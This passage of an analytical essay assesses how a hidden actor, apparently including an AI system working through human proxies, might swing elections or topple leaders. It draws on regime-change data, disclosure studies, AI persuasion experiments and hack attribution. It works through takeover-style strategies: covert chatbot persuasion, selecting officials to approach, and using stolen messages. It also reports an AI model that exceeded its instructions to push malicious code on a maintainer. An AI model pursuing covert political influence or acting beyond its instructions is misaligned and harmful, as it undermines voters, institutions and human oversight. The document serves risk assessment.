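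That is enough to matter in many countries. Levin calculates that a shift of about 3 points would have changed the winner in seven of the fourteen US presidential elections from 1960 on, if it also occurred in the decisive states. But it would not have saved Orbán in 2026, because reversing Tisza's lead of 18.6 points would have taken a shift of 9.3 points.

Levin also estimates how particular elections would have gone without the intervention. In November 1972, seven months after Barzel failed to replace Willy Brandt, the Soviet Union secretly helped Brandt's party in the West German election. The party won 230 seats to the Christian Democrats' 225, and Levin estimates that it would have lost by 216 to 236 without the help. If so, communist governments kept Brandt in power twice in one year. But Levin gets this figure by subtracting the model's estimate of the effect of secret help from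 the actual result, so it is not independent evidence that Soviet help achieved anything in West Germany.

We can use an average gain in votes to estimate roughly how often secret help would change the winner. Suppose that without help, the favoured side's margin would follow a bell curve centred on a tie, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Help that added 2.26 points to that side's vote share would move the margin in a two-party race by about 4.5 points and change the winner in about 17% of elections. If races were usually less close, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the figure would be about 9%.

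### How well covert regime change fits

O'Rourke's data on covert regime change, with 25 successes in 64 attempts, are the nearest available base rate for installing a government. The success rate varied a lot with the aim, according to the list of cases that O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, provides:

- Offensive operations, against the Soviet Union and its allies or other military rivals, succeeded in 3 of 23 cases.
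- Preventive operations, meant to stop a country from becoming a threat, for example by joining a rival alliance, succeeded in 12 of 24.
- Hegemonic operations, all of them in Latin America and the Caribbean, succeeded in 10 of 17.

The method matters more for an actor without soldiers. In The Washington Post in December 2016, O'Rourke broke down a slightly earlier count of 66 attempts by method. Support for armed groups succeeded in only 5 of 36 cases, while sponsored coups succeeded in 9 of 14. In the other 16 cases, the United States secretly funded, advised and spread propaganda for parties in foreign elections, and its side won 75% of the time.

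The 75% figure is far too optimistic for an actor that has only information, although the election cases look like the closest match, because the United States was funding established parties, some of them already in government. O'Rourke counts Italy from 1947 to 1968 and Japan from 1952 to 1968 as one success each. In both countries American help went to parties that governed for most of that time, so it mainly kept a friendly government in place. Many of these parties would presumably have won anyway, given the modest gain Levin finds.

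Counting a long operation as one case also mixes different methods together. Chile from 1962 to 1973 counts as a single success, although Salvador Allende, the candidate Washington most wanted to stop, won the presidency in 1970 and it took a military coup to remove him.

The 9–17% chance of changing the winner is probably a better starting estimate for a capable state that secretly helps a willing party. The estimate should be lower for an actor that has only information, unless that actor is much better than the CIA at choosing and using it. Both estimates cover only the chance of getting a preferred party into office, not the chance that the party will obey afterwards.

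According to the reviews by Rovner and colleagues, O'Rourke found that installed governments moved no closer to American foreign policy. In a 2016 article, O'Rourke and Alexander Downes had already examined why foreign-imposed regime change seldom improves relations between states. An important reason, they argue, is that new leaders need support at home to survive and can lose it by doing what the foreign sponsor wants. A human acting as an AI's proxy would face the same conflict.

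Most operations also "failed to remain covert", according to a finding quoted in a War on the Rocks (2019) review of O'Rourke's book. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, attributes the failures partly to how US agencies planned operations together. An AI system coordinating its own copies might avoid some of those problems, but it would still have to deal with a proxy who needed local support.

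### What voters do when they learn about corruption

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for about ten days, then posted a summary online and gave it to the media. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared municipalities audited before the October 2004 local elections with those audited afterwards. It covered 373 municipalities where the mayor could run again, and measured corruption by counting cases of rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated bills.

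On average, an audit before the election lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But voters seem to have reacted to what the auditors found. The mayor's chance fell by about 7 points when the auditors reported two violations and by almost 14 when they reported three. In municipalities with a local radio station, two violations lowered it by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. A hidden actor might therefore gain as much from getting a trusted body to clear its preferred candidate as from exposing the rival.

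The estimates of 7 and 14 points depend on leaving out eleven municipalities with more than five violations, as Ferraz and Finan do in their preferred analysis. With those included, the straight-line relationship between corruption and punishment is only about half as steep and no longer statistically significant, although a curved one still fits.

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) found much less effect. Independent teams planned seven field experiments in six countries and agreed in advance how to analyse the combined results. They completed six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Less than two months before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters truthful information about local politicians through flyers, text messages or videos. The information ranged from budget irregularities to how often a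 legislator took part in debates.

The researchers called the information bad news if it was worse than a voter had expected. Bad news changed support for the incumbent by an estimated +0.36 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.80 to 3.51), and good news by +0.62 points (−1.95 to 3.19). These estimates draw on 24,007 observations, and thousands of other reasonable analyses gave almost the same result. Voters had things to learn, since their earlier opinions of politicians were almost unrelated to the politicians' actual performance. But the information didn't noticeably change what they thought of the politicians' honesty or effort.

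### Why surveys and field experiments disagree

*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined the existing experiments on corruption and voting. In field experiments, which give voters information before a real election, corrupt candidates lost approximately zero percentage points. In survey experiments, which ask people how they would vote after reading about a candidate, they lost about 32.

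Part of the gap arises because everyone in a survey reads the accusation, while many people throw a flyer away. If a quarter of recipients take in the accusation and become 8 points less likely to support the mayor, the average effect is 2 points. The six coordinated trials could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more, so they would probably have missed it.

Survey respondents also give up nothing by rejecting a hypothetical corrupt candidate. In a real election, the alternative may belong to a party the voter dislikes or be just as corrupt. Respondents may also be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they would vote for a corrupt candidate. Incerti therefore doubts that survey experiments describe real voting, but thinks field experiments may underestimate the effect because their treatments are weak.

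Voters' expectations matter too. Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2019) told Mexican voters about misspending by their mayors. They found, as Kuran's account would predict, that voters rarely punished mayors they already believed to be corrupt.

Voters probably punished mayors more after the Brazilian audits partly because the information was public. An opposition candidate in one small city showed the report on a large screen downtown, and the mayor lost by 200 votes. Three of the coordinated trials also tested public delivery, which could create common knowledge. Dunning and colleagues report a large effect for good news, mostly from one trial, and none for bad news, which only weakly supports the idea that publicity matters.

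The studies also measure different things. Ferraz and Finan's main figures are for the chance of winning, which can change much more than the share of the vote. If a mayor were in an even race and the margin had a standard deviation of 20 points, losing 3 points of the vote would lower the mayor's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points.

A national leak is more like an audit reported on local radio than like a flyer, because most voters hear about it and rival politicians repeat it. I expect it to reduce a leader's vote by a few points in a typical election, but none of these studies covered a prime minister or president.

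### Russian accounts and stolen emails in 2016

Russia's 2016 operation used fake social media accounts as well as stolen emails. The Internet Research Agency, which had close ties to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly between April 2016 and the election and collected the posts in their feeds.

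The researchers estimate that 32 million Americans may have seen at least one post from these accounts. But 1% of the users in the study accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

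Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions or votes. They estimate that exposure reduced the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. By itself, this doesn't rule out a decisive effect, because a shift of 0.39 points would account for Clinton's 0.77-point loss in Wisconsin, one of the states she needed.

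However, the estimate is for Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, even the top of the interval would shift the whole electorate by only about 0.16 points and change the margin by about 0.33 points, less than half of what Clinton needed in Wisconsin. So the Twitter accounts alone very probably did not decide the election, unless the people exposed differed from the rest in ways the study couldn't adjust for. The study doesn't cover Facebook or the stolen emails.

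Nobody has a convincing estimate of the leaked emails' effect. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued that Russia's operations probably helped Trump win. Debate moderators asked Clinton about passages from her leaked speeches, and survey respondents who watched those debates were more likely to think she said one thing in public and another in private. But people who watch debates differ from people who don't, and viewers also heard Trump attack her honesty. In December 2016, Harry Enten of FiveThirtyEight compared Google searches for WikiLeaks with opinion polls. Searches peaked in early October, while Clinton was still rising in the polls, and Enten concluded only that WikiLeaks might have contributed to her defeat.

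Better statistics probably wouldn't settle it, for several reasons:

- News about the emails reached the whole country at once, so there was no comparable group of voters who hadn't heard it.
- Other stories broke at the same time, including the recording of Trump. On 28 October the FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress about newly found emails that might bear on its investigation of Clinton. Many voters may have confused the different email stories.
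- The emails came out in batches, so researchers can't simply compare polls from before and after a single date.
- The effect would have been too small for polls to detect, since a shift of 0.39 points in the right states could have been enough.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) also says that too many things drive voters' behaviour for anyone to isolate the effect of an influence operation. It says US government investigations have therefore focused on how common the operations are and what methods they use.

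### What US intelligence found about 2024

In 2025, US intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of the 2024 presidential election. Sources told The Record about it in September 2026. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agencies had no evidence that any foreign adversary successfully interfered. They did conclude that Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant, and it aimed to help Trump and hurt Kamala Harris.

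This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "interference" usually has a narrow meaning in this field. The Council on Foreign Relations uses it for covert efforts to disrupt voting or vote counting, such as bomb threats at polling places or altered voter databases. Propaganda, secret campaign money and other attempts to change voters' minds count as influence, however many people they persuade.

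The assessment's full text was still secret when Matishak wrote, so its exact definition wasn't public. If it follows the usual one, the finding means that the agencies saw no sign of successful tampering with the election process. It doesn't measure how many votes the influence campaigns changed, and it can't show that none of the campaigns mattered. The finding would also be the same if the agencies had missed an operation.

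Matishak also reports that administration officials, discussing the 2026 midterms, said AI tools had allowed a wider range of groups to run influence campaigns, including some with few resources. This is evidence about the number of campaigns, not about how well they work.

### Rare large effects

An average effect close to zero could hide a few leaks with very large effects. Suppose a leader loses 20 points from one damaging disclosure in fifty and nothing from the other forty-nine. The average loss is then 0.4 points, which hardly any study could distinguish from zero, although the rare large loss would still matter a great deal to a leaker.

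The sample sizes that researchers would need grow quickly as the effect gets smaller. In a simple experiment on an evenly divided electorate, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about

n = 3.92 / d²,

where d is the effect as a fraction of the vote. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Effect on the vote | People needed in each group |
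|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |
| 0.4 points | 245,000 |

Real experiments need more people than this. With 24,007 observations, Dunning and colleagues could detect only effects of about 5 points or more, partly because they had to separate good news from bad and often assigned voters in groups rather than individually.

To estimate how often a disclosure has a huge effect, researchers need to study more separate disclosures, not add more voters to the same experiment. If none of six independent campaigns has a huge effect, the true rate of such effects could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 117 campaigns has one, the limit would be about 2.5%.

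The averages do limit how common large effects can be, though. The confidence interval for bad news in the coordinated trials extends to a loss of 2.8 points. If each disclosure causes a loss of either 20 points or nothing, at most about 14% of disclosures like those in the trials could be causing the 20-point loss. Occasional disasters could still happen, but this limit is hard to reconcile with the idea that damaging information usually destroys a politician.

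A capable actor would select its targets, and could get better results than average by looking for close elections, a leader whose reputation rests on honesty, or documents that contradict what voters believe. It could also try repeatedly. With a 2% chance of an exceptional effect each time, fifty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. But a single country has too few elections for that many attempts, so repetition only helps an actor that doesn't mind which country it succeeds in.

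These studies of disclosure all look at voters, who had no part in some of the most dramatic cases, such as Paetongtarn's removal. There seems to be no list of leaks against national leaders, including those that had no effect, that could be used to calculate how often such leaks lead to a leader's removal.

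## Experiments on political persuasion by people and by AI

Researchers have also tested campaign visits, calls and messages by randomly assigning which voters receive them. In American general elections, this contact mostly doesn't change people's minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In both sets, the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero.

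Some campaigns won more votes by finding out early which voters were open to persuasion. Kalla and Broockman's *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* describes how Working America, a canvassing organisation, used early experiments to choose whom to talk to. In one state this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. An AI system that can hold thousands of conversations a day could run many such experiments cheaply.

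### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Chatbots change people's stated opinions much more than campaigns do, at least among people who have agreed to talk to a chatbot. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for an average of about nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

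A model with the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points more than the control group. The researchers then tested what would increase the effect:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different tuning | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 possible replies each time (open models) | 2.3 |
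| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change the person's mind most, and used it to choose what to send. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched that of a much larger commercial model. So an actor would not need the biggest model to be persuasive.

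Tailoring the argument to the person added very little, even though it is what many people fear most. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But both studies gave the AI only fairly basic information about participants, not their private emails.

Factual claims mattered most to persuasion, and each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the claims and found that the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

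A persuader can also mislead without lying, by disclosing facts selectively in conversation. David Rand, who worked on this study, pointed out that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. An actor running its own model could leave out both safeguards.

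### Voters in three countries

People often have weak opinions about policies, so changing their minds about candidates is a harder test of persuasion. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments held before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which people talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates.

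In the United States, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot supporting Trump had a smaller effect, according to Science in Poland. These shifts were about four times as large as the measured effects of advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Rand told AFP that in Canada and Poland the effects were nearly three times as large as in the US, and about one in ten people switched their stated vote (*Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

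Most of the chatbot's persuasive effect again came from facts. When the researchers stopped it from using them, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and, according to Polskie Radio, by 78% in Poland.

People seem easier to persuade on questions they have thought less about. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that opinions shifted by almost 15 points in a related test on a Massachusetts ballot measure. By contrast, most Americans had already had years to make up their minds about Trump.

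*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and also found that AI outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But advertisements are a low standard for comparison, because campaigns usually achieve little.

### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to try. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

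The human persuaders came from four groups:

- 132 randomly recruited online workers.
- 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the ten policy questions themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time.
- 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the questions a week in advance.

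The best performers in each of the last three groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, about £8 on average, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI.

The main outcome was the average of three 0–100 ratings of agreement with a policy. The table shows how far each group moved these ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

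| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI also converted more of the people who began by opposing the policy. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

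Coaching the debaters didn't help much. Forty-three of them had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters made more factual claims afterwards, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their reply length and speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12, so its advantage came mostly from the amount of information it could deliver. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

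The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence, compared with a non-political chat.

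That is a large relative difference, but people may be much less willing to follow an AI's advice when more than a pound is at stake. Linch (2026) makes this criticism in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* and calls the set-ups contrived. Linch places AI persuasion somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional when reach and other social skills are counted as well as argument.

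The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. AI is now better than very good human persuaders at this task, but superpersuasion would presumably mean a bigger lead that didn't depend on typing speed.

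### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A hidden actor often can't announce that it wants to change someone's mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot keeps quiet about it. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally;
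- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a survey experiment assigns participants to an openly persuasive conversation, whereas a chatbot can't force its users into one. People who ask for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet give a chatbot no opening to discuss economic policy. Even when the topic comes up, the chatbot has to fit its argument into an answer to some other question, where making 37 claims would almost certainly reveal that it was trying to persuade.

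Timing may also explain some of the difference. The effects of the hidden arguments had up to eight weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end. People may also have heard very few of the hidden arguments, so the result doesn't show that they resist such arguments when they hear them.

The experiment also didn't test an actor who argues openly but lies about who it is. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more successfully than 98% of real users. Unlike most voters, though, these readers wanted an argument.

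### From a conversation to an election

To change an election result, an actor has to reach voters, get them to talk, and change their votes. The change has to last until election day, and the people who changed their minds have to turn out. If they would otherwise have voted for the main rival, a rough formula for the change in the margin is

2 × a × b × s × k × t.

Here a is the share of the electorate the actor reaches, b is the share of those reached who will talk, s is the share of those who talk who then switch, and k is the share of switches that last. t is turnout among the people who switched divided by average turnout. The 2 is there because each switch counts twice in the margin.

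Getting people to talk looks like the hardest part. During the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied at all, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

Suppose an actor texted every voter and 1.7% replied. If one in ten of those who replied switched their vote, a third of the switches lasted, and these people voted at the average rate, the margin would change by about 0.11 percentage points. To reverse Clinton's 0.77-point loss in Wisconsin, about seven times as many people would have had to reply. This estimate is optimistic because the one-in-ten figure comes from study participants who completed a whole conversation.

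Money is much less of an obstacle. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the cost of persuading voters with AI and with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, they estimated $48–75 per persuaded voter for AI and $100 for ordinary methods. At the AI price, the roughly 40,000 switched votes that would have changed the 2016 result would cost $2–3 million, but an actor would probably run out of people in the right states willing to listen before it ran out of money.

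Because the effects of persuasion fade, it is more useful shortly before people vote or act. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. An actor could also keep talking to the same people, but researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Opponents can weaken the effect in several ways:

- They can reveal the purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 British policy questions tested.
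- They can attack the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less good at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they had heard that it was biased against their party.
- They can answer the argument. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy beliefs.

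Warnings don't remove the effect, though. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. Rival campaigns can also use AI, so a campaign would need better AI, a larger audience or a stronger case to keep an advantage.

People who change their minds may still not vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on opinions and on actions could be unrelated, and that fact-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. The best method for changing opinions may therefore be a poor way to get people to vote.

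Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on real elections. In the 2026 midterms, Republicans paid for about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence against a huge effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The polling error could have many other causes, and most of the money went to advertisements, which are less persuasive than conversations.

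The calculation is different for anyone who controls a chatbot that people already use, because they don't have to find an audience. Suppose half the electorate initially opposes their candidate, everyone uses the chatbot, and hidden persuasion makes one in a hundred opponents switch. The margin would change by 1 percentage point, which is more than Clinton needed in Wisconsin.

The real effect would probably be smaller. The 1-point result was for an economic policy, and people's choice of candidate is probably harder to change. No single chatbot reaches everyone, and many of its users never discuss politics with it. Still, access to a popular chatbot would probably be more useful to a hidden actor than a slightly more persuasive model.

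### Persuading a few people who matter

An actor who wants to remove or install a leader may not need to persuade the public. Two votes saved Willy Brandt in 1972, and six judges removed Paetongtarn. Persuading a judge, a minister or an executive differs from moving public opinion because a public campaign can benefit from thousands of small shifts in opinion, while a single official whose opinion moves by 13 points on a 100-point scale may still do nothing.

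Officials also have more to lose than participants in an experiment, who can agree with a chatbot about tax policy without consequences. A legislator who deserts their party may lose their career. Officials have advisers who can check claims, and several months is plenty of time to do so.

The experiments with ordinary people give a few hints about how AI might do:

- AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. It fell from 7.0 points for people at the 25th percentile of knowledge to 5.4 at the 75th. Most officials know far more about their own work than these participants knew about policy.
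- An AI that pretended to be a human colleague would have to write at a believable speed, and at human speed it only matched the debaters. It could get around this by sending long memos.
- The persuaders and participants were strangers. Officials mostly listen to people they already know and trust. An AI could try to build that trust over months, but these experiments used single conversations.

An AI that was only as persuasive as a champion debater could still be valuable, because it could keep up hundreds of correspondences at once. It could also try to change what officials expect one another to do, which matters most if the coordination account of coups is right. None of the experiments described here tested whether AI can change those expectations.

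Contacting more officials, unlike contacting more voters, raises the risk that someone reports the approach. Suppose an actor needs two defectors from a parliamentary group of 246, the size of Barzel's in 1972. If each member has a 1% chance of agreeing, approaching all of them gives a 71% chance of getting at least two. But if each also has a 2% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody does is under 1%. If the actor instead picks ten members who each have a 20% chance of agreeing and the same 2% chance of reporting, it has a 62% chance of getting at least two defectors and an 82% chance that nobody reports it. These numbers are invented and treat each person's decision as independent, but they show why knowing whom to approach matters so much. Stolen private messages would help an actor identify those people.

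There is little direct evidence on how well AI can persuade individual decision-makers. The closest example is from a 2026 cybersecurity test described in AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). An AI model went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer could make the decision alone, as a judge or minister might. But we can't infer from one attempt how often this would work, and accepting code is a routine decision for a maintainer.

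Better evidence is hard to get for practical reasons. Detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,600 people in each group, which is more ministers than any country has. Ministers are also unlikely to spend months in an experiment, and secretly manipulating a judge's decisions would be unethical and probably illegal. Even the Zurich researchers, who studied ordinary Reddit users, dropped their study after a backlash.

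Montesinos and the Stasi both had months or years to work on particular politicians, and both ended up paying them. This is indirect evidence that argument alone was rarely enough, though the surviving evidence probably exaggerates the role of money. Montesinos kept receipts for his bribes, but he would have had no similar record of a politician who changed his mind after a few conversations.

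## Investigations into who was behind an operation

Investigators of a hack or a fake-account campaign rarely find records as complete as Montesinos's receipts, which showed who took his money and how much they got. They start from fragments, such as an internet address or a payment, and have to work out which machines carried out the operation, who used them, and who gave the order.

Investigators may identify who ran an operation without establishing who directed it. In 2021 someone sent threatening emails to supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Malfors' *Identifying Yutek-NN Personnel Linked to Past Cyber Campaigns Serving Russian State Interests* (2026) names the man who controlled the accounts and infrastructure. It also names, with low confidence, a person who may have directed him on behalf of interests associated with the security service and the president's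 office.

### How investigators combine clues

Investigators draw on five main kinds of evidence:

- Technical traces include internet addresses, malicious software, website registrations and the hidden information that programs store in files.
- Working habits include a group's preferred email provider, its usual type of server and the hours it keeps.
- Payments matter because somebody has to pay for servers and websites.
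- Intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages or broken into the attackers' own computers. They seldom publish this evidence.
- Insiders can talk, and other people can steal an operation's internal files.

Technical traces mostly identify machines. Payments and the operators' habits can connect those machines to a group, but evidence of who gave the orders usually has to come from intelligence or insiders.

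Each clue is often weak, so investigators combine several. The standard rule for doing this is

odds after a clue = odds before it × (chance of the clue if the suspect did it ÷ chance of the clue if someone else did).

Suppose the odds that a certain agency ran an operation start out even. Investigators then find three of the agency's habits in the operation, each three times as likely to appear if the agency was responsible as if it wasn't. If these clues are independent, the odds rise to 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. But a competent imitator might copy all three habits together, in which case they count as little more than one clue and the probability is only about 75%.

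### From Guccifer 2.0 to named officers

The 2016 hack of the US Democrats is the best public example of investigators tracing a hack from the computers used to the people responsible. On 14 June 2016 the Democratic National Committee announced that Russian government hackers had broken into its network. The next day a blogger called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a Romanian who had carried out the hack alone.

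Two years later, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) alleged that officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, logged into a server in Moscow on the afternoon of that first post. Between 4:19 and 4:56 pm, they allegedly searched for phrases including "some hundred sheets", "think twice about" and "company's competence". The post appeared at 7:02 pm and contained those phrases. Prosecutors didn't explain how they knew about the searches. They may have had a search company's records, or an intelligence agency may have had access to the server.

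The money connected Guccifer 2.0 to DCLeaks, a website that published stolen emails and claimed to be the work of American activists. The officers mostly paid in bitcoin, which records every transaction on a public ledger:

1. On 14 March 2016 they used funds from one bitcoin address to buy an account with a VPN, a service that hides a user's location.
2. On 28 April they spent the rest of those funds on leasing a server in Malaysia, which later hosted DCLeaks.
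3. On 6 July they used the VPN account to log into Guccifer 2.0's Twitter account.

They had also opened the VPN account from a server used to register websites for the hacking. This linked the people publishing the documents to the people who stole them. The officers had used hundreds of email accounts and many false names to keep their purchases separate, but they reused a few accounts, which was enough to connect the purchases.

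The indictment named twelve officers, with their ranks and units. Unit 26165 did most of the hacking, and Unit 74455 helped release and promote the documents. The commanders of both units were among the accused.

Prosecutors did not say who above those commanders had approved the operation. US intelligence agencies had concluded in January 2017 that President Vladimir Putin ordered it, but they published little of their evidence. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so the prosecutors have not had to prove their account at trial. The public evidence is therefore very strong about which machines were used, strong about who carried out the operation, and much weaker about who ordered it.

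### Eight years to name the Macron hackers

In 2017 the public clues about the hack of Emmanuel Macron's campaign also pointed to the GRU, but France did not officially blame it until 2025. In *The "Macron Leaks" Operation*, Jeangène Vilmer (2019) separates the disinformation, the hack and the leak, and warns against assuming that one actor was behind all three.

The disinformation was the easiest part to trace. Much of it came openly from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and most of the rest came from the American far right. French researchers examined 400,000 tweets attacking Macron and inferred from when they were posted that most came from abroad, particularly North America. American activists were also the first to publicise the stolen files.

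The evidence about the hack built up slowly:

- In April 2017, before the files came out, the security firm Trend Micro linked fake login pages aimed at the campaign to APT28, a hacking group tied to the GRU. It had found internet addresses and malware similar to those in the Democratic hack.
- Another firm, ThreatConnect, found that whoever registered the pages had used an email provider and a type of server that APT28 favoured. It still declined to confirm Trend Micro's conclusion.
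- Some of the leaked spreadsheets named a Georgiy Roshka, in Cyrillic, as the last person to edit them. In October the Russian outlet The Insider reported that a man of that name had registered for a 2016 conference as a specialist from Unit 26165.
- In July 2018 US prosecutors named the same unit in the Democratic hack, as Meduza's *Three days before Trump sits down with Putin* (2018) pointed out.

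Roshka's name was either left in the files by mistake or planted there. Security consultant Rob Graham said that anyone wanting to frame Russia would have edited the files to leave this sort of clue. APT28 itself apparently tried to frame others in 2015, when it took the French channel TV5Monde off the air and displayed banners of a "Cyber Caliphate".

Just after the leak, the scholar Thomas Rid put the probability of a Russian operation at about 60%. The later evidence about Roshka would raise that to 94% if it was ten times as likely to appear with the GRU guilty as with the GRU innocent. Someone who suspected that this evidence was planted would use a much smaller number than ten, and might reasonably stay close to 60%.

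In June 2017 the head of France's cybersecurity agency, Guillaume Poupard, said the attack was so simple that practically anyone could have done it. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) said that the GRU had used APT28 to try to destabilise the 2017 elections. According to Global Voices' *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services* (2025), this was the first time France had accused Russia on the basis of its own intelligence.

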